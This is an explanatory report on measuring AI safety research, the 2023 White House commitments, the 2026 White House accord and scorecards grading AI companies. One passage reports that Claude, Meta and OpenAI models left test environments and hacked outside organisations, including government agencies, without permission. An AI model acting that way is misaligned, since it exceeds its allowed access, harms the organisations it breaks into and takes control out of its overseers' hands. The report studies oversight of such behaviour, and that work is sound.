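A better study would compare topics that narrowly won a workshop with topics that narrowly missed getting one. ICML 2026 would be a good place to start, because Neu and Paquette had to turn down about 26 of the roughly 70 proposals on their shortlist for lack of rooms.

With the chairs' permission, researchers could use the 70 proposals to define the topics, then count main-track papers on each topic for two years before the workshops and three years after. If papers on the accepted topics grew by 60% and papers on the narrowly rejected topics grew by 50%, the estimated effect of a workshop would be 10 percentage points.

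The comparison has some problems:

- **The chairs didn't choose at random.** They wanted topics that would excite attendees, and those might have grown faster anyway.
- **Some losing topics got a workshop regardless.** A rejected proposal on agents, for example, may have lost to another on agents. The study would have to leave such cases out.
- **Losers can try elsewhere.** A team that ICML rejects can apply to NeurIPS, which would make the estimated effect too small.

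Review scores would help with the first problem, because researchers could compare proposals just above and just below the cut-off. ICML used no outside reviewers, but NeurIPS assigned at least two to each of its 2026 proposals. ICLR collected at least three reviews of each of its 2026 proposals, although its chairs then judged the high-ranking ones on softer criteria.

A lottery would be better still. ICML's chairs could have picked 30 of the 70 proposals on merit and drawn the other 14 at random from the remaining 40. One lottery could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations of the topics' growth rates. Five years of lotteries would lower that threshold to about 0.4. Even then, the result would mostly apply to workshops in general, since only nine of the 44 accepted workshops were about safety under the broad counting rule.

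Following individual researchers would make it easier to study safety alone. The organisers of the first Agents in the Wild workshop, which had 235 submissions, could compare authors whose papers they narrowly accepted with those whose papers they narrowly rejected, and see which group published more safety papers over the next three years. This would measure whether a workshop keeps people in the field, but it would provide little evidence about whether workshops bring in new people, because everyone who submitted was already interested enough to write a paper.

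### Does safety research measure safety?

A rise in safety papers matters less if many of them are about making models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Its title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

They started with 12 benchmarks of general capability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighting of the benchmarks, *PC*₁, along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is

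capability score(*i*) = (*B* · *PC*₁)(*i*).

Among chat models, this single number accounted for 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

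| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
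| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model. They suggested three reasons why people present such work as safety research: work by well-known safety researchers gets the label by default, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants from funders who care about safety.

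The finding about half of benchmarks doesn't mean that half of papers have the same problem. When researchers compare the same model with and without a new training method, a higher safety score can't come from choosing a more capable model. Ren and colleagues respond that researchers often abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a serious problem for companies' announcements, which compare new models with old ones, but a smaller one for papers that keep the model fixed.

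Safety scores may also correlate with capability across models because the companies with the most capable models do more safety training. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests separating the two by changing a model's behaviour and checking whether its safety score changes while its capability stays the same. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerabilities much more than added capability alone would predict.

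More capable models do not always look safer, either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. Ren and colleagues' results on weapons knowledge show the same pattern.

Later tests partly confirm the original finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. One widely reported bias score seemed to measure reasoning more than bias. But tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, measured something distinct.

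The choice of metric and models can also change the answer. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which models judge whether an agent's actions were unsafe. Models with more general knowledge did better overall (a correlation of 0.71), but were barely better at recognising safe behaviour as safe (0.16). When the team had tested only nine models, that second correlation was 0.85. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, enough to be fairly confident about correlations near 0.8 but not about those near 0.4, their cut-off for a low correlation.

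These results matter for the paper counts because 94% of the safety papers in Silva's data rely on automated metrics. The classifiers also used only titles and abstracts, where authors would present capability work as safety. Common benchmarks for alignment training and for supervising advanced AI closely track capability, and these two areas make up 27% of the safety papers in the three-conference classification. Many of those papers may use better measures, so 27% is only a rough estimate of the share open to the objection. The objection applies less to red-teaming, since resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability. Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability, the largest subfield, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

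## What have AI companies promised?

The leading AI companies promised the US government in 2023, and again in 2026, that they would manage the dangers of the models they train and release. The 2026 promises are clearer about who should check the work and by when, but neither set includes a penalty for breaking them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made very similar ones that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

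| Subject | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour before release |
| Information | Share what they learn about risks with each other and with governments |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders |
| Flaws | Give outsiders a way to find and report problems |
| Labelling | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images |
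| Disclosure | Publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they suit |
| Research | Study dangers to society, such as bias and loss of privacy |
| Benefits | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change |

Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. A company clearly breaks the first if it releases a model without any outside testing, but almost any AI company could name a project that satisfies the last.

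The July text also limited its promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company could therefore keep selling its existing chatbot without testing it again, or release a new one weaker than GPT-4 without testing it at all. The limit matters less now, because the leading companies' new models are far more capable than GPT-4, but it still excludes small models, which can do harm if enough people use them.

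The companies agreed to start immediately but set no dates for particular steps. They invited outsiders to examine their models, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues therefore had to develop their own indicators to grade the companies. The July signers said the promises would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

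### What is in a safety framework?

A company's own safety framework can be more detailed than a joint commitment, which has to suit every company that signs it.

Companies usually start by naming a few severe dangers, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. For each danger they set a threshold, which is the level of ability at which they treat a model as dangerous. They also specify which tests they will run, what safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold, and who in the company decides.

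For example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its thresholds for doing so was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. It made the model's weights harder to steal and added protections against requests for help with such weapons.

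This kind of rule is easier to check than a promise to be careful, because an outsider can compare the published test results with what the company did next. But normally the company runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the thresholds.

### How the 2026 accord came about

By September 2026 several companies had admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) adds Google and lists government agencies among the victims. These four companies were among the six that later signed the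 accord.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. New Vision reports that on 21 September over 20 governments, including those of Germany and Canada but not the United States, said companies should have to test their most advanced models and let independent reviewers examine them.

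Eight days later it had a voluntary alternative, largely designed by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before, where Zuckerberg discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the executives met President Trump for lunch on 29 September, as Stan (2026) recounts in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped to shape the text. It is under 400 words long, perhaps because it was written in a few days and its drafters needed everyone to agree.

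More than 30 people sat at the table, but only six besides Trump signed: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later lists of signatories name SpaceX instead. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies, which had both signed in July 2023, did not sign this time. Microsoft's missing signature matters because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

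The document is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The title is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not in its usual sense. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to do the same. He also asked Congress to write the term into law, Basu reports. The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

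### Four layers of controls and auditing

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection, which Mascellino describes in most detail.

| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them hacking systems "in unintended ways" |
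| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems |

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

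The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With the committee, a team with such a warning should be able to report it to directors who don't run the company. The directors could still ignore the warning, but they couldn't later deny knowing about it.

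An external auditor adds more if it works independently of the company's internal team. Suppose a company's monitoring has failed, and the internal team and the auditor each have a 30% chance of overlooking the failure. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if the auditor only reads the internal team's records, it will tend to overlook the same things, and the chance could be close to 30%. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but the companies choose their own, and none of the four layers specifies what an auditor can see.

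Breaches of the promise about hacking should be the easiest for outsiders to detect, since the victims may notice them. The word "unintended" makes sense because companies sometimes want their models to probe computer systems for weaknesses. But it also means that after an incident, people may argue about what the company intended, and the company knows much more about that than anyone else.

"Robust internal controls", by contrast, could describe almost anything short of an obvious failure. The companies have to fix the problems they identify, but no layer requires them to withhold a model if they can't. A good safety framework requires more of a company on that point than the accord does. The layers also don't involve publishing the auditor's findings, so the public might learn of a bad audit only through a leak or a lawsuit.

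Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had already promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. If it had done so a week later, people would probably have given the accord some of the credit.

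### The dates agreed in December

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed on five steps, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over its models' safety |
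| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet and check compliance |

These are the most specific promises the companies have made together at the White House. Each company promised to have an auditor under contract by December 31, but the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline and not receive its first audit until 2028.

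The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without knowing what to check against. The board committees have to meet by the day the standards are due, so if a company uses all the time it has, its directors will review controls that have barely started to operate. They could check that the right documents exist, but it would be too early to tell whether the controls work.

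The commitment to a board meeting is weaker than the others because it only requires companies to try. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January.

Only the roadmap has to be public. A company can form a team, hire an auditor, adopt standards and hold a board meeting without announcing it, so journalists and researchers will have to ask whether it has. The companies could make checking simple by naming their auditors and publishing the standards, which would reveal little to a thief or a competitor.

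### How signatories and officials described it

Among the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and Amodei added that how to deal with AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion." Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework." That reasonably describes companies meeting to set their own standards, but it is less fair to the third layer, in which an outsider is supposed to do the grading. Huang was the most enthusiastic, and said that developers were "moving together as one."

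Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Although it relies on outside auditors, he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The venture capitalist David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, compared the meeting to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference where 44 countries discussed postwar economic cooperation. The accord has so far produced a promise of regular meetings, whereas Bretton Woods led to the International Monetary Fund, which has its own staff, money and rules.

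Scott Kupor, who helps lead the task force, and some of his colleagues argue that the accord could work without a regulator. They believe that audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law, which governs what companies tell investors. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that they think these implications rival traditional government oversight.

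The reasoning is presumably that an audit creates evidence of what directors knew. In a hypothetical case, an auditor tells a company's board in March that its monitoring has failed. In April the company tells investors its controls work well. In June one of its models hacks a hospital, the share price falls, and investors sue. The auditor's report is evidence that the directors knew the April statement was false. Without the audit, they could have said they believed it.

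This is a real incentive, but it mainly protects investors. If a model harms people without affecting the share price, investors have little to sue over. The threat is also weaker for companies whose shares the public can't buy, such as OpenAI, which had just postponed its plans to sell shares to the public. Companies can reduce their legal risk by warning investors in advance. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make it hard for an investor to claim that the company had hidden the danger.

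Kupor also argues that fixed rules would soon be obsolete because AI is changing so fast. Johnson made a similar point about Congress, telling reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. The speed of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that requires audits and penalises companies for skipping them, since such a law could leave the details to the auditors. The signatories themselves left room for later legislation in the accord's last paragraph.

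The administration's task force has 120 days to advise the president on whether self-regulation is enough. If that period began when Trump set up the task force around the start of October, it will end at about the same time as the January deadlines, before the auditors have much to report.

### Critics and supporters

Most critics objected to the lack of consequences. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He considered the audit the strongest measure in the accord but said it wouldn't stop incidents like the recent hacks. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when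 the consequences of such hacks would grow as models improved.

Pascal's point about the race is the hardest criticism of the accord to answer. The six signatories can now see that the others have made the same promises, which should make it a little easier for each of them to be cautious. But Microsoft, Amazon and every company outside the United States are free to skip the four layers, and Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology.

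The accord also had supporters outside government. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

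Barbry still saw some value in the accord, saying that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", particularly when more people are calling for regulation. Duball noticed that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC would be the most natural agency to act against a company for deceiving its customers about an audit.

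### What became more specific, and what did not

| | White House commitments, 2023 | A company's safety framework | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies by 2024 | One company | Six companies |
| What they promised | Eight subjects, from testing to climate research | Tests, thresholds and safeguards for severe dangers | Four layers of controls and auditing |
| By when | No dates for particular steps | Usually when a model reaches a threshold | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
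| Who checks | Nobody named | Mostly the company itself | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What follows a breach | No stated penalty | Usually no outside penalty | No stated penalty |

In 2023 the companies invited outsiders to look for flaws in their models. The biggest change by 2026 was that they also agreed to let outsiders assess the companies' own controls, which could reveal a problem before any model has done harm. The deadlines are also an improvement, because without one it is hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

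The companies also promised less in some respects. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised to label AI-generated images, study bias and publish what their models can do. The accord's four layers include none of these promises, though the five companies have not necessarily given them up. Leaving them out probably makes the accord more useful, because a board committee can oversee a short list of dangers more closely than a long one that includes child protection and climate change.

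The standard companies have to meet is still vague. In 2023 nobody defined how much testing was enough, and in 2026 nobody has publicly defined "robust" controls or said what a company should do about a model it can't make safe. The minimum standards due on 31 January could settle some of this. But they are internal standards, so each company may write the rules for its own audit, and a company with weaker standards could pass more easily.

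## How well do companies score on their promises?

Academics and campaigners have graded AI companies on several sets of promises. On the most detailed scorecard, which covers the 2023 White House commitments, companies averaged 53%. Scores on several others are lower, but graders often marked companies down for publishing little, regardless of what they did in private.

### From eight promises to one score

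Wang and colleagues first split each promise into indicators that they could mark yes or no, keeping to the original wording. They split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

They then searched for anything relevant that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't. If the two graders disagreed on any of the 480 scores, the whole team settled it.

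The overall score is the share of indicators that a company passed:

score = (indicators passed ÷ 30) × 100%.

OpenAI came first with 25 passes, or 83%. Its five failures included those on detecting insider threats and reporting its model's limitations. Apple came last with four passes, or 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

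| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
| Research on dangers to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

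Promises with more indicators count for more in the overall score. Publishing information makes up 23% of it and rewarding outsiders only 7%, although the White House never ranked the promises. If all eight counted equally, the average would drop to just under 50% and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place, but OpenAI would still be first and Apple last.

Different versions of the paper give the overall average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The latest version, in the proceedings of an October 2025 conference, gives 54% in its abstract but 53.3% in its results. The detailed scores add up to 256 passes out of 480, which is 53.3%.

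The figures for model weights are also inconsistent. The 17% average and the count of 11 companies at zero are correct only if Palantir passed none of the three indicators. In the detailed scores, it passed all three, which would raise the average to 22.9% and leave ten companies at zero. Either way, companies scored worst on this promise.

### When a zero means silence

Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, but silence is easier to justify for some promises than others. Companies have a security reason to say little about model weights, but they have no reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they don't know about. Eight companies scored zero on that promise, and most of them probably had no such scheme.

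The Future of Life Institute dealt with the same problem differently in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), leaving out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. If Wang and colleagues had dropped their three indicators on weights, their overall average would have risen to about 57%.

Companies have sometimes graded themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta thought it had kept its promise to share information about risks by publishing material on its models. Wang and colleagues counted that material as public reporting, but for the promise to share information they wanted evidence that Meta had shared more than it made public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding software bugs but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, and it got no point.

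A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later passed OpenAI on both indicators for this promise. OpenAI may have changed its rules in the intervening five months, or the graders may have accepted a narrower scheme. Stein-Perlman thought the promise so vague that a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies".

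The two assessments agree more closely on testing. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the White House text mentions explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with testing for all the listed dangers.

### Early signers and the Frontier Model Forum

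The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for companies working on frontier AI safety. The six companies that were members at the end of 2024 took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September.

These are nearly the same finding, because six of the seven companies that signed in July were the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below even the September group's average. Signing early was therefore associated with a high score only among the Forum's members. They include some of the richest companies in the world and have large research and policy staffs to write the documents that earn points.

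Members also earned a point for membership itself, because one indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. That explains about three percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members. The rest could reflect company size, older habits of publishing, or some influence from the Forum, which has issued guidance on safety frameworks. The scores aren't enough to separate these explanations, because they cover only signers on one date.

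### Election promises, graded by letter

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich to protect elections from deceptive AI-generated content. Its eight promises included detecting fakes and educating voters. A year later, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, published its grades in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

The graders had three sets of statements from the companies: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates for the accord's website, and replies to the Brennan Center's own questions. They marked each promise as met, partly met, or not met/not reported. They left out promises that didn't apply to a company, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm. Across the three sets, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the promises.

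These scores measure what companies reported, and the graders accepted those reports as true. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" marks went to companies that had sent no report. Google got "partly met" for educating the public when it wrote vaguely about supporting media literacy, and "met" when it told Warner it was spending €25 million on it. The final table used each company's best answer, so companies that replied more often had more chances to score well.

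Even if a company truthfully reports the steps it took, the report can't show that the AI Elections Accord caused them. Adobe's list of steps in the accord's *Progress Update* begins with two groups that it co-founded before the accord to label the origin of digital content. The Brennan Center has graded the companies only once, so its grades can't show whether they have improved. It recommended that signers of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits.

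### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. This promise is the easiest to grade because a company that publishes no framework has broken it.

Graders still disagree slightly about how many companies have published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signers had failed to publish one, including all three Chinese signers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six. The two extra companies are IBM and Samsung. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.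 Counting those two documents raises compliance from 60% to 70%.

The count has barely changed among the companies checked since. The Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published a framework, two years after signing.

Stelling's team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, also graded the 12 published frameworks. They scored each one from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

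The criteria describe an ideal framework, which is much more than the companies promised in Seoul, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it broke two-thirds of its promises. The graders also read only the frameworks, so a company could score well for a policy it ignored or badly for good practices it never wrote down. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

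SaferAI's scores don't yet show a comparable trend, because its 2024 edition also counted research papers and reports on individual models. Its newer scores for Anthropic are already out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had graded.

### Letter grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of its index. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to protection for whistleblowers. Most of it was public, but the institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

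Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for AI that could escape human control.

The best grades have improved a little since the first edition in 2024. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes a magazine report that Anthropic got a C that year and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing. But between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta's grade rose, and the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

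Some of that fall may come from a harder test. The institute added indicators on military work and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey. But the experts had substantive complaints too, including that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause.

These grades measure companies' safety practices more than whether they kept their promises. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it could get an F for having no framework without breaking a promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) says that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance, partly because China already regulates advanced AI, and that this lowers their grades.

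The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. One indicator is whether a company's people have endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. Since the experts chose their own weights, outsiders can't tell how much either indicator affected the grades. Both belong to the area on information sharing, which has ten indicators, so their effect on the overall grade was probably small.

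Mistral objected to its grade on different grounds, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe "behind closed doors". This is a fair complaint about one indicator, which rewards companies for preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since Meta published one while also releasing open models.

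### Transparency, scored out of 100

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with some help from AI agents.

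The average score was 40 out of 100. It had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier improvement seems to have disappeared. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models.

The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025, which makes the fall hard to interpret. They also graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below the 2024 average. But adding them doesn't explain why Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29. Some companies had clearly become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

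### Why the same company gets different scores

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks | Wan and colleagues: transparency | Future of Life Institute: safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Middle group | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Middle group | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | Middle group | C |
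| Meta | 67% | 21% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | No framework | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Didn't sign | 16% | 14 | F |
| Mistral | Didn't sign | No framework | Bottom group | F |

IBM has the most puzzling results. It is far ahead on transparency, average on the White House promises, and absent from the list of published safety frameworks. The transparency index covers topics such as data sources and energy use, which IBM can disclose fully without a plan for catastrophic risks. IBM also sells mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that such companies got about five times as many points as the others for openness about what goes into their models. Business customers may ask more about this before they buy.

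Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top places on the White House promises, but the five that Wan and colleagues graded on transparency all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking and see little benefit in a very high one.

Google DeepMind and Meta rank in a different order depending on what the graders read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because its framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute's experts also considered research and actual testing, where Google DeepMind is stronger. They graded its framework slightly higher too, a C to Meta's C−, though they worked from SaferAI's list of indicators. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, and a one-point gap was weak evidence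 of a difference to begin with.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on the White House promises is equally slight. It comes from a single indicator, and the two graders initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores.

The scorecards are more consistent about the lowest-scoring companies. xAI and Mistral did badly on every scorecard that included them. This is weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be, because the scorecards share some contributors and source material. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House and the transparency scores, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's evidence and indicators. Still, different people assigned the final grades, using different standards.

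### Do published scores make companies disclose more?

The best evidence that they do comes from the transparency index. In 2023 the researchers looked for information already public. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then published. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company graded in both years revealed some.

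A score could rise for many reasons, but here the companies put the information into documents they wrote for the index. Some of it might have come out anyway, and some was easy to reveal, such as the fact that a company had paid nobody to create training data. But several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used, which AI companies often keep secret.

The scores for 2025 suggest that this pressure fades or works only on some companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. Among the six companies graded in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, which would be surprising if a public ranking were a strong incentive.

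Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them now take part, after showing little or no interest at first. He is promoting his own index, and xAI has just stopped taking part, but a company presumably has to look into its safety practices to answer dozens of questions about them.

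The index is less clearly responsible for better safety frameworks. Five companies published fuller frameworks before the summer 2026 edition, but the institute notes that legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe. News coverage can have the same effect as a grade. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that it restricted what former staff could say about the company.

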